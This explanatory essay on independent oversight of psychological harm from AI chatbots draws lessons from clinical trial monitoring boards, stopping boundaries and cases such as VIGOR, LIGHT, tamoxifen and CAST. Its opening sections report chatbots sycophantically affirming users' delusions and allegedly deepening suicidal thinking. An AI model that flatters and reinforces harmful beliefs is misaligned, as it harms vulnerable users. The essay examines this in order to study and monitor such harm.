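# Independent monitoring of psychological harm from AI chatbots: what clinical trial boards can and cannot teach

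## What harms are at issue, and who looks for them now?

More than a billion people use AI chatbots, mostly for work, study and everyday questions. Some also talk to them about loneliness, anxiety or thoughts of suicide. Since 2024, psychiatrists, bereaved families and journalists have described users who came to serious harm during long exchanges. Nobody yet knows how often such harm occurs or how often the chatbot causes it.

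Outside boards check the results of many clinical trials for signs of harm as the data come in, and public agencies collect reports of harm from medicines on sale. Nothing equivalent exists for the psychological effects of chatbots. Independent monitoring would let people who do not answer to a chatbot's maker see evidence of what is happening to its users and press for changes when that evidence shows harm.

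### The products

Companies build general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to help with almost any task. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Therapy and wellness apps, such as Wysa, offer conversation or exercises meant to improve mental health.

In practice, people turn to general chatbots and wellness apps for much the same reasons. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) lists loneliness, a shortage of therapists, therapists who do not take insurance, and the tools' low cost and easy access. Estimates of how many people do this depend on how the question is worded. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, a write-up of an expert panel from January 2026, reports that 22% of adults and 13% of under-18s have used a chatbot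 for mental health advice. One panellist, the psychiatrist John Torous, put the share who have used one for "emotional support", broadly defined, at one in three.

Regulation tends to follow what a company says its product is for. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues point out in *Technological folie à deux* (2025) that the rules for medical software do not cover general chatbots, because companies do not market them as medical products. A monitor that covered only the products those rules cover would miss the ones most people use. In March 2026 the World Health Organization published the conclusions of an expert workshop. According to *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, the workshop's first recommendation was to treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, whatever the makers intended the product for.

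### The alleged harms

Reinforced delusions have drawn much of the attention. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds regardless of the evidence, such as that the neighbours are spying on them or that they have a divine mission. Friends will often push back, but chatbots often do not, partly because of how developers train them. People rate sample replies, and developers adjust the model towards the replies that rate well. Because people tend to like agreement, this training produces a habit of agreeing and flattering, called sycophancy. Dohnány and colleagues argue that sycophancy can set up a loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot affirms it, the user comes back more certain, and the chatbot, whose replies depend on the conversation so far, affirms the stronger version.

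To test whether such a loop could occur, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user with varying levels of paranoia. Another played a chatbot with one of six styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. No human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the result shows what the model will write but provides little evidence about who falls ill. However, two of the researchers report similar dynamics among patients with emerging psychosis and mania in their British clinics.

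*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of real conversations, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional beliefs, including dangerous ones. "AI psychosis" is the popular name for the problem, not a diagnosis, and the problem appears to be uncommon. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of the cases were people in a first episode of psychosis. Such people may be especially vulnerable, or some of them may have been falling ill anyway and happened to be using a chatbot.

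The gravest allegation is that chatbots worsen suicidal thinking. Several families have sued AI companies after a relative's suicide, claiming that a chatbot led the person to it or supported the plan. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) covers one death in unusual detail because the family chose not to sue but shared nearly 1,800 pages of conversation. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, using it as a therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how much she was suffering. ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

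Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That is plausible, but a chat log cannot show whom she would have told if ChatGPT had not existed.

Emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people are less dramatic and may affect many more users. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy use was associated with more loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mostly among the most isolated participants. It is unclear whether heavy use causes these problems, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Children are a particular worry because they are still learning how to get on with others. SmarterArticles reports that Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state and found that roughly two to four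 children per classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

*Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author Ramos, has a longer list, which adds encouragement of eating disorders, sexual harassment, violent impulses and several other harms ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment). They searched academic databases, news media and technology journalism from November 2024 to July 2025. The piece, which they describe as anecdotal, is openly polemical and mixes harm to real users with stress tests, in which a researcher poses as someone in trouble and nobody gets hurt. A collection like this can help in deciding what to look for, but it can't be used to estimate how common any of the harms are.

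Many users also say that chatbots help them. Dohnány and colleagues list reports of greater happiness, insights free of judgement and fewer suicidal thoughts. Panellists at the National Academy of Medicine thought that a chatbot could help someone begin a difficult conversation, and that a simulated relationship could help people who are lonely or marginalised, though both carried risks. For someone who cannot find or afford a therapist, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. A monitor that counted only harms would therefore misjudge restrictions, which could prevent some injuries but also take away support that other people rely on. The evidence of benefit, much of which consists of users' own accounts, is no firmer than the evidence of harm.

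### Testing, monitoring and advising

Public debate about chatbot safety often conflates testing, monitoring and advising. Testing means sending a model prepared messages before release and scoring its replies. Monitoring means checking after release whether users are coming to harm. Advising means telling a company what it ought to do, and an adviser may do it without seeing test results or user data.

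The Rottenberg case shows how much testing and monitoring can differ. When NPR asked OpenAI about suicide risk, a spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is trained to recognise warning signs, refuse harmful requests, encourage contact with a trusted person or professional, and point users to services such as 988. A test can check for all of these. ChatGPT's recommendation to Rottenberg would have passed a test that checked only whether it included the crisis line. Monitoring would have had to establish whether people who receive that recommendation go on to get help. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that these tools do not connect people at risk with the right kind of care.

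The conditions in which these harms are said to arise are also hard to reproduce in tests. Dohnány and colleagues note that developers often rely on fixed sets of short simulated conversations, whereas real conversations can last for days and the chatbot's behaviour can shift during them. People in psychosis or mania may also write in ways that are rare in a model's training data, and the model's behaviour is least predictable on such input.

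Several groups now do some part of this work:

- Company teams test models before release and run automatic filters on conversations afterwards, which catch overt danger better than a slow build-up.
- Advisory councils, OpenAI's among them, give companies outside opinions that the companies are free to reject.
- Regulators do little monitoring of general chatbots in the United States, where no federal regime covers them and state laws form a changing patchwork.
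- Academics test models from outside, survey users and study conversation logs.
- Patient, parent and advocacy groups publicise cases and campaign for rules, and some bereaved families go to court.
- Journalists find individual cases and investigate them, as Patricia Clarke did for *The Observer* with support from the Pulitzer Center.

Many people are looking for these harms, but the companies hold most of the data. Outsiders mostly have to work from cases that reach them, and a family that never sees the conversations can't report what was in them. Even with better access, researchers would still have to decide what to count. Torous told the National Academy of Medicine panel that researchers had neither a list of AI-inflicted harms nor methods for measuring them, and that the focus on suicide left less severe but still significant problems unstudied.

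The research field is very young. The AI Psychological Research Coalition, a US non-profit that grew out of conversations in September 2025, held its first conference at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on October 19 and 20, 2026. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended. As the title of the coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) suggests, participants were still agreeing on what to study. According to SmarterArticles, they settled on seven areas, including acute mental illness, dependency, relationships and child development. Campaigning organisations helped to found the coalition, which describes its literature review as a joint effort of research and advocacy. A monitor would probably need more distance from both companies and their critics to be believed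 by both, though the coalition's ties to advocacy need not make its science worse. The health organisation PATH has also announced a global commission, the *Consumer AI and Mental Wellbeing Commission*, saying that evidence has not kept pace with use.

### Two models from medicine

A trial monitoring board, officially called a data monitoring committee (DMC) or a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), is a small committee of outside experts that reviews a clinical trial's results while the trial is still running. Its members are usually doctors and at least one statistician. In a typical large trial, patients are randomly assigned to get either the new treatment or a standard treatment or placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know who got what. The board, however, can periodically see unblinded interim data, meaning the results so far, with each group's treatment identified. If patients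 on the new drug are dying more often, the board may see it long before anyone else does. It can then recommend changing or stopping the trial to the sponsor, the company or agency that runs the trial and is legally responsible for it.

Pharmacovigilance is the system for collecting and assessing reports of harm from medicines already on the market. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send in reports, and specialists search them for signals, which are patterns that suggest a drug may cause a harm and warrant investigation. Regulators can then require a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it. The system exists because trials are too small to find rare harms. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%, chance of seeing at least one case. Once millions of people take the drug, there will be hundreds of cases,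 but specialists can find them in the reports only if people send them in.

Both systems record adverse events, which are harmful occurrences during or after use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. Someone who breaks a leg while taking a trial drug has had an adverse event. So has a chatbot user who is hospitalised with psychosis after weeks of long conversations, even if the illness would have developed anyway. The definition leaves out causation because a single case can rarely establish it. Causation is judged later, by comparing many cases.

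Frances and Ramos, in Psychiatric Times, propose drug regulation as a template for chatbots, with trials before release and surveillance afterwards. Neither part fully suits chatbots. A trial board knows who received the treatment, has a comparison group, and can recommend a halt before the product goes on general sale. A chatbot is already on the market, without a comparison group of people randomly assigned not to use it. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs after release, is the closer match in timing, but it depends on somebody noticing a harm and connecting it with the product. A person with a delusion may not think anything is wrong, and a therapist may not know that a patient uses a chatbot. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist on the National Academy of Medicine panel, tells fellow clinicians to assume that any patient might be using one.

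The trial board is still worth studying because, unlike ordinary pharmacovigilance, it gives outsiders regular access to confidential data under rules agreed in advance. That access matters more for chatbots than for pills, because a chatbot company may hold the whole conversation, while a drug company does not know what happens in a patient's home. Rottenberg's family learned of her conversation with a chatbot only months after her death, when her best friend asked to see her laptop.

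## What makes a clinical trial's monitoring board independent?

The idea of a formal trial monitoring board goes back to 1967, when outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote what became known as the Greenberg report. Federal agencies were running large, multi-hospital trials of treatments for heart attacks and other serious diseases. According to *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, the advisers formalized a structure for such trials and recommended periodic reviews of the results as they accumulated.

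*Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance from the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains the advisers' reasoning. Someone had to look at the results during a trial, because otherwise patients might go on taking a treatment that was already hurting them. But the people who had designed or were running the trial might not judge those results objectively. A doctor who has spent years on a treatment can easily put a few early deaths down to bad luck. The advisers therefore wanted experts from outside the trial to review the results.

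A clinical trial's monitoring board is independent only if its members, besides being honest, have no stake in the result and receive data that nobody with a stake has filtered.

### When a trial needs a board

Most clinical trials don't need to have a monitoring board. FDA regulations require one only for emergency research in which some patients cannot give consent, for instance because they are unconscious. NIH and some other government funders require boards for certain trials they pay for. Otherwise, the FDA only gives advice. It recommends a board for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness, and suggests considering one if the patients are fragile or there is reason to suspect serious side effects. For most other trials, it advises against a board because of the extra expense and administration.

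In February 2024, the FDA proposed an update to its 2006 guidance, titled *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). In the draft, the agency "strongly recommends" a board wherever participants risk hospitalisation, heart attack, stroke or death. The draft is still not binding. The FDA's web page describes it as neither final nor in effect, and Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), a post from a company that provides services to boards, described it the same way on July 31, 2026. The 2006 guidance therefore remained the official version.

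European rules give sponsors similar discretion over whether to appoint a board. In its *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) says a board is usually necessary in trials for life-threatening diseases and may be warranted in trials with children, who cannot describe what is happening to them as adults can. Teerenstra (2025), a statistician who worked on the agency's later advice about boards, mentions plans for a revision, but the EMA's *Data monitoring committees* page still lists the 2005 text as current. The EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), an international standard for running trials, says only that sponsors "may consider" a board.

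### Choosing the members

The sponsor usually appoints the board, sometimes through a steering committee it set up to lead the trial. The sponsor also covers the members' expenses and often pays them a fee. In an early draft of its guidance, *On the Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2001), the FDA thought a board could have as few as three members. It also suggested that some boards include a person with the disease, or a close relative of one, who was not taking part in the trial.

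Financial conflicts are the easiest to define. Under the 2024 draft, members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their pay for board work. The FDA extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors, since a member could profit from a drug's failure as well as its success. The EMA rules out the sponsor's employees and anyone involved in running the trial. It also counts a plan to co-author the trial's publications as a conflict, though a non-financial one. It doesn't want members to serve at the same time on the board of another sponsor's trial in the same disease area.

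An intellectual conflict is a strong, known opinion about the treatment. A doctor who has publicly called a drug a breakthrough or a danger may interpret ambiguous numbers to fit that opinion, and the FDA considers such people usually unsuitable. The same rule would keep both prominent critics and company consultants off a board that monitors chatbots.

The people who know most about a treatment have often formed a view of it or worked with the companies that make it. The FDA acknowledges that too rigid a definition of independence could exclude them. Under the ICH standard, conflicts need only be "managed". The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) is stricter. It requires every member to be independent of the sponsor, and a committee that includes insiders must go by another name, such as "safety review committee". Such a committee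 can be useful in early trials, when hardly anyone outside the company knows the drug, but sponsors may not present it as independent.

Members normally serve until the trial ends, so they don't depend on the sponsor to renew their terms. The sponsor might still try to replace a member who asks awkward questions, so the FDA wants written procedures for removing members or disbanding the board, including how the sponsor will tell the agency and explain why. Monitoring a chatbot has no comparable end point, so board members would need fixed terms, with similar protection against early removal.

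### Agreeing the rules before the data arrive

A board works under a charter, which either the sponsor or the board drafts and the other accepts. The FDA wants every member's agreement on record before anyone analyses interim data, and ideally before the first patient joins, when neither side knows which rules will suit it. If the board had already seen a worrying number of deaths, those deaths would drive any argument about whether it may call an extra meeting.

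The DAMOCLES Study Group (2005), in *A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees*, drew on reviews and interviews to design a standard version. The group found a consensus that members, investigators and sponsors could usefully settle many matters in advance. The FDA's 2024 draft has a long list of them, including:

- the questions the board should answer and the recommendations it may make;
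- how often it meets, how it can call an extra meeting, and how many members must attend;
- what data it will receive, who will prepare the reports and who else may see them;
- who may attend each part of a meeting, and what happens to the minutes;
- how the sponsor will check candidates for financial and intellectual conflicts.

The charter or the trial's statistical plan also contains any stopping boundaries, the thresholds at which the board considers recommending a stop. The FDA says the board should not redesign the trial after seeing unblinded data. If members could change the definition of success after seeing the results, they could make a failing drug look effective or a good one look ineffective.

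Regulators can check afterwards whether everyone kept to the charter. A company applying for approval in Europe should submit the board's working procedures and all its reports, including those from closed sessions. In the United States, the FDA may ask for the charter before the first interim analysis and for the meeting records after the trial.

### What the board sees and the sponsor does not

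Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients, half on a new drug and half on a placebo. Doctors at each hospital record what happens to their patients without knowing who is taking the drug. The sponsor, or a firm it hires, checks those records, also without knowing this. If an outcome requires judgement, such as whether an episode of chest pain was a heart attack, a separate committee may decide whether it meets the trial's criteria. The board stays out of that decision because its members know who is taking the drug, which could sway them.

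A statistician who is not a member of the board then matches the outcomes to the treatments and writes a report. The board has its own statistician, who votes and can question the analysis. The FDA thinks the trial is safest if the statistician who writes the report is independent of both the sponsor and the board and has no say in changes to the trial. The EMA is particularly worried about giving this job to an employee of the sponsor or to the contractor that will analyse the final results, since either might pass on what they know. But a complete outsider may not understand the trial well enough to notice that something is wrong, so the FDA also wants the statistician writing the report to know the trial in detail.

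The report typically has an open part and a closed part. If 40 of the 2,000 patients have gone into hospital, the open part gives only the total. The closed part shows how many were in each group, perhaps 30 on the drug and 10 on placebo. The sponsor receives the open part, which doesn't show whether the drug is dangerous. Labelling the groups "A" and "B" would not reliably hide which is which, because a reader who expects a certain side effect could often guess. The FDA treats results coded this way as unblinded.

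Meetings follow the same division. The sponsor, the trial's doctors and sometimes FDA staff can attend an open session, which deals with matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data. Only the board and the reporting statistician attend the closed session, where they compare the groups' results. They look at benefits as well as harms, because a drug that prevents many deaths may be worth some serious side effects. Afterwards the board gives the sponsor its recommendation, which is usually to continue the trial and can be a single sentence. If the board wants a change, it shares only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide.

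The board keeps separate minutes for its open and closed sessions, and the closed minutes stay with the board or the reporting statistician until the trial ends. The EMA also warns sponsors not to try to learn results by asking the board questions. Even an innocent question, such as whether the trial needs more patients, can lead to an answer that reveals the trend in the results.

This secrecy protects the comparison between the groups. Early results swing widely, and a striking difference after 50 events may have vanished by 200. A doctor who hears that the drug seems to be working might enrol different patients or watch them less closely, and patients who think they are on placebo might leave. The trial could then fail to show whether the early difference was real. Secrecy also helps the sponsor. If another company's study gives a reason to change the trial, a sponsor that has not seen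 its own results can make the change without anyone suspecting it of tilting the outcome.

Closed sessions could protect users' privacy and let members of a chatbot monitoring board speak freely. In a trial, closed sessions also let the board know more than the sponsor does, but they would not give a chatbot board that advantage over the company, which already has the conversations.

### VIGOR: a chair with shares in the sponsor

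In the VIGOR trial, Merck compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. Vioxx turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks, and Merck withdrew it in 2004. Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, chaired the trial's monitoring board.

NPR's *Timeline* (2007) of the drug's rise and fall reports that on February 7, 2000, Weinblatt stated on a form that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock. On February 15 he agreed to a new consulting contract with the company. NPR also found that a Merck employee had attended all the board's meetings, including its private deliberations, and had written the minutes. Weinblatt rejected any suggestion of a conflict, saying that the board had completed its task before his consulting work. However, patients were still in the trial when he agreed to the contract, and the timing of his consulting has no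 bearing on the shares he owned.

Weinblatt did not simply do what Merck wanted. In January 2000 Merck balked at planning an analysis of heart problems in VIGOR, preferring to wait and combine the results with those of other studies. Weinblatt pushed for an immediate analysis. The two sides settled on one that covered only heart problems reported by February 10, at least a month before the last patient left the trial. A chair without Merck shares might have accepted the same deal, but nobody can know, and conflict rules exist to prevent that doubt.

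The employee's presence was arguably the more serious breach. Owning shares may not affect a member's judgement, but having a sponsor's employee in the closed session defeats the session's purpose, whatever her intentions. The FDA published its draft guidance on boards only in November 2001, after VIGOR had finished. Merck ran another Vioxx trial, protocol 078, with no monitoring board, as the company disclosed that December when the FDA raised questions about the safety data.

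### LIGHT: a sponsor that published the interim results

The LIGHT trial went wrong even though nobody accused its board of a conflict of interest. It tested Contrave, an obesity drug developed by Orexigen, a small US company. Regulators had demanded a long trial of the drug's effects on the heart because one ingredient seemed to raise blood pressure. According to AJMC's *From Contrave Saga Renewed Faith in Trials Built on Trust*, the plan was to assign about 9,000 patients to Contrave or placebo and have an independent board check the results after a quarter of the expected cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, had occurred.

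That check ruled out a doubling of risk, and the FDA approved Contrave in 2014 partly on that basis. It also showed 41% less risk in the Contrave group, as TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports. With three-quarters of the events still to come, everyone was supposed to keep that figure confidential. But according to the FDA, Orexigen shared the results widely within the company and with business partners. It also used them in a patent application that claimed a benefit for the heart.

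The figure became public with the patent in March 2015, although the FDA had expressly asked Orexigen not to disclose it, according to Citeline's *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released*. The company's shares rose 32% in a day. BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015) reported that Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the trial, called the release "strictly forbidden" and said the board had not approved it.

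By May the benefit had largely gone. At the halfway point there had been 90 events on Contrave and 102 on placebo, according to BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015). By a rough calculation, patients on Contrave did worse than those on placebo in the second quarter of events. The first quarter was about 96 of the 192 events, and a 41% reduction implies roughly 36 on Contrave and 60 on placebo. That leaves about 54 on Contrave and 42 on placebo in the second. Nissen said in Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* that the fuller results showed neither benefit nor harm.

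The companies ended the trial on the advice of its steering committee, which Nissen chaired. He told TCTMD that the committee had not wanted to stop the trial but that the release left it no choice. In a medical journal editorial carried by The Hospitalist's *Research improprieties, misleading claims*, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty accused Orexigen of ignoring the board and defying the FDA.

A board can keep its meetings closed, but it has little control over results once they are shared outside the board. LIGHT's interim results had to be shared because the FDA needed them to decide on approval. Nissen and Thomas Fleming, the chair of LIGHT's monitoring board, had proposed approving drugs on the basis of early results from such trials (NEJM, 2015). Both men knew the risks of interim data well, yet the arrangement still relied on a company keeping quiet about a result that could raise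 its share price by a third.

### Can the sponsor choose and pay the board?

VIGOR and LIGHT both involved breaches of good practice, but even a sponsor that follows every rule can pick the board members who will judge its drug. The EMA concedes that this creates "unalterable relations" between the sponsor and the board, and that complete independence is desirable but not always possible.

A board can have some independence even when the sponsor chooses and pays its members. Their fee need not depend on what they recommend. Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules remove the most obvious problems, and regulators can read the records later. Having a government funder choose the members would not remove every conflict, since the FDA notes that government sponsors have potential conflicts of their own. The sponsor also benefits from a board that others trust. If the sponsor's staff see interim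 results, or if the board seems unwilling to challenge the sponsor, regulators may distrust a favourable result that took years of work.

These replies address payment better than selection. A sponsor can choose people it expects to be easy-going, and under the FDA's draft it also vets them. Regulators want chairs who have served on earlier boards, so a chair who hopes for more invitations has a reason to avoid seeming difficult. Neither agency's guidance compares boards picked by sponsors with boards picked by someone else, so the size of the problem is unclear.

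The strongest restraint on a drug company is probably that it needs a regulator to accept its results before it can sell the drug. A company can offer a general chatbot in the US without such approval. If it chose and paid its own monitoring board, the board would have the same weakness as a trial board, and the company would have much less to lose by choosing one that wouldn't challenge it.

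## When does a trial board call for a stop, and who decides?

A board that meets every few months during a long trial will probably see some worrying numbers, even if the drug is safe. While patients are still taking the drug, the board has to judge whether those numbers reflect a real danger or chance. Statisticians have devised thresholds to help it decide. The board cannot halt the trial itself, so its advice has an effect only if somebody else acts on it.

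### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Statisticians often express the difference between two groups as a z value, which is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce. If a drug has no effect, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of trials. Researchers who analyse their results once, at the end, and treat any such value as a real effect will therefore be wrong about an ineffective drug one time in 20.

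A board checks the results several times during a trial, and each check can produce a false alarm by chance. If the drug does nothing and the board checks after each fifth of the data, stopping the first time z passes 1.96, the probability of a false alarm is about 14%. For five separate trials it would be higher, 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The risk is lower within a single trial because each check includes all the earlier data, so the results overlap. Colton's lecture slides, *Data and Safety Monitoring Boards* (2010), give a rate of 19% for ten checks and 25% for twenty. If the checks continued indefinitely, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

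DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999), three researchers with long experience of trial boards, warn in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* that a treatment rarely gets a second chance. If a board stops a trial over a false alarm, doctors may never trust the treatment again, and funders may not pay for another trial to find out whether they should.

### How stopping boundaries work

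The usual remedy is to set a higher threshold for early looks. A widely used version comes from the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming. For five equally spaced looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold at look k is z = 2.04 × √(5/k).

| Look | Share of data | Threshold for z | Chance of a result this extreme at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
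| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.85% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The formula in effect requires the same gap in deaths between the groups at every look. In a trial that expects 200 deaths, that gap is about 29. At the end, a split of 115 to 85 would be enough. After only 40 deaths, the split would have to be 35 to 5, which would almost never happen by chance. The method therefore makes it very hard to stop early, when results swing most, but makes the final test only slightly stricter, with a threshold of 2.04 instead of the usual 1.96.

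Other methods set different thresholds. Stuart Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look, about 2.41 standard errors for five looks, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to show an effect at the end. Richard Peto and colleagues recommended a threshold of three standard errors for any early stop.

O'Brien and Fleming's formula assumes that the board fixes the number and timing of its looks at the data in advance. But boards postpone meetings, and they call extra ones when something worries them. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this with a method called alpha spending, named after the 5% false-alarm rate ("alpha"). Before the trial, the statisticians choose a curve that sets how much of the 5% the board may have used by the time a given share of the data is in. A curve modelled on O'Brien and Fleming's boundary allows almost none of it to be used in the first fifth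 of the trial. The running total reaches about 0.08 percentage points at 40% of the data, 0.8 at 60%, 2.4 at 80% and the full 5 at the end.

At each meeting, the statistician uses the curve to work out how much of the budget has become available since the last meeting, and sets the threshold so that the probability of a first false alarm at this meeting equals that amount. If the board adds a meeting at the halfway point, the statistician reads the value for 50% off the curve and adjusts the later thresholds so that the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

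### The tamoxifen trial

The Breast Cancer Prevention Trial, which began in 1992, tested whether the cancer drug tamoxifen could prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. According to the trial's report, *Tamoxifen for prevention of breast cancer*, a research network called the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project randomly assigned 13,388 women to tamoxifen or a placebo. To see how a stopping boundary would work in such a trial, suppose that at an early look 70 women on placebo and 36 on tamoxifen had developed breast cancer.

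The two groups were almost the same size, so if tamoxifen did nothing, each of the 106 cancers was about equally likely to occur in either. The standard error of the gap is then the square root of 106, or about 10.3. The supposed gap of 34 gives a z of 34/10.3, or about 3.3.

If this had been the second of five equally spaced looks under O'Brien and Fleming's formula, the threshold would have been 3.23 and the result would just have crossed it. At the first look, the threshold would have been 4.56 and the result would have fallen well short. This example only illustrates the method, since the trial had its own results and monitoring plan.

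Even a result past the boundary would not have settled whether to stop the trial. The women taking tamoxifen did not have breast cancer, and the drug raises the risk of blood clots and cancer of the womb lining, so a fall in breast cancer did not necessarily mean that they were better off overall.

On March 24, 1998, the monitoring committee recommended telling the women and their doctors which pill each woman had been taking. According to *Breast Cancer Prevention Trial Results Published*, the research network took the data to the National Cancer Institute two days later, and both accepted the advice. They agreed that offering tamoxifen to the women on placebo and others at high risk mattered more than anything else they might learn by continuing. Oncology News International's *Tamoxifen* reported that treatment ended 14 months early, with 45% fewer breast cancers in the tamoxifen group.

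The decision gave women on placebo the chance to take a drug that worked, but it also weakened the comparison between the groups. *The importance of long-term follow up of participants in clinical trials* says that, regrettably, the trial can provide no long-term information. Researchers on IBIS-I, a similar tamoxifen trial, kept more of the comparison. They told all the women the overall result, and most agreed not to learn which pill they had taken. After a median of 16 years, more than three-quarters of those who had not developed cancer still didn't know, according to *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, and the researchers could see that the benefit was continuing.

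### Harm usually needs less proof than benefit

Boards generally recommend stopping a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would want for benefit, which the FDA considers usually appropriate. If a board waits until harm is beyond doubt, more volunteers will be injured while the evidence accumulates.

The MERIT-HF trial, which tested metoprolol in people with heart failure, required stronger evidence to stop early for benefit than for harm. Doctors already gave the drug to patients after heart attacks but feared it might be dangerous in heart failure. As DeMets and colleagues describe, the board needed a z-score of 3.5 to consider stopping early for benefit, while the threshold for harm started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3 by the end. The drug turned out to save lives, and the results crossed the benefit threshold halfway through the trial.

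The best-known stop for harm came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors widely prescribed three drugs that could suppress the irregular beats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent deaths, but nobody had tested that assumption in a randomised trial.

When less than 20% of the expected deaths had been recorded, 56 patients (7.7%) taking encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 (3.0%) taking placebo. The same rough calculation as for tamoxifen gives a z of about 3.8 in the direction of harm. That would not have reached the 4.56 in O'Brien and Fleming's table, but it did cross CAST's own boundary. The board recommended stopping both drugs, the trial's steering committee agreed, and the FDA immediately alerted doctors. CAST later stopped its third drug, also because of excess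 deaths.

The drugs in CAST suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended, but more patients died on them than on placebo. A company that measures only whether its chatbot gives the recommended reply to a suicidal user could similarly miss harm to that user.

DeMets and colleagues argue that a board should want stronger evidence of harm before stopping a trial of a treatment already in wide use than before stopping a trial of a new one. A widely used treatment puts more people at risk, but if the trial stops with a doubtful result, doctors who already believe in the treatment will keep prescribing it, and there may not be another chance to get a clear result.

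For example, millions of women took hormone therapy after the menopause, partly because their doctors believed it protected the heart. Ellenberg and Shaw (2022) explain in *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility* that the large Women's Health Initiative trial had failed to show that it did long before the trial ended. Announcing "no benefit" early might not have persuaded anyone to stop taking the pills. The trial of combined oestrogen and progestin continued until 2002, when its board unanimously recommended stopping because the risks exceeded the benefits. Garnet Anderson, of the trial's coordinating centre, and her colleagues report that it had enrolled 16,608 women and ended about three years early.

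More patients can die if a board waits for a clear result. In VEST, a trial of the heart-failure drug vesnarinone, deaths on the drug began to outnumber those on placebo. A small earlier trial had found far fewer deaths on the drug, 13 against 33 on placebo. The VEST board met more often but let the trial continue, even after a survival benefit had become extremely unlikely. By the end, 292 patients had died on the higher dose and 242 on placebo, in groups of nearly equal size.

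DeMets and colleagues defend the decision because it produced a more definitive answer. Vesnarinone also seemed to improve patients' daily lives, and some might have accepted a higher risk of death in exchange. Still, the patients who joined late bore much of the harm of getting that answer. Ashby and Machin (1993), in *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees*, describe this conflict between people about to enter a trial and everyone who would benefit from a reliable result. A statistical boundary cannot settle the conflict, because the boundary depends on how much weight its designers gave each side.

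### Why boards sometimes depart from the boundary

In the CARET trial, smokers and people who had worked with asbestos took beta-carotene and vitamin A to try to prevent lung cancer. They developed 28% more lung cancer than people on placebo, and 17% more of them died. These results did not meet CARET's criteria for stopping. But a Finnish trial of beta-carotene in about 28,000 male smokers had just found the same unexpected pattern, and the CARET board recommended stopping treatment. The trial ended 21 months early. A stopping rule based only on CARET's own data would have left out the Finnish result, which was the best reason to stop.

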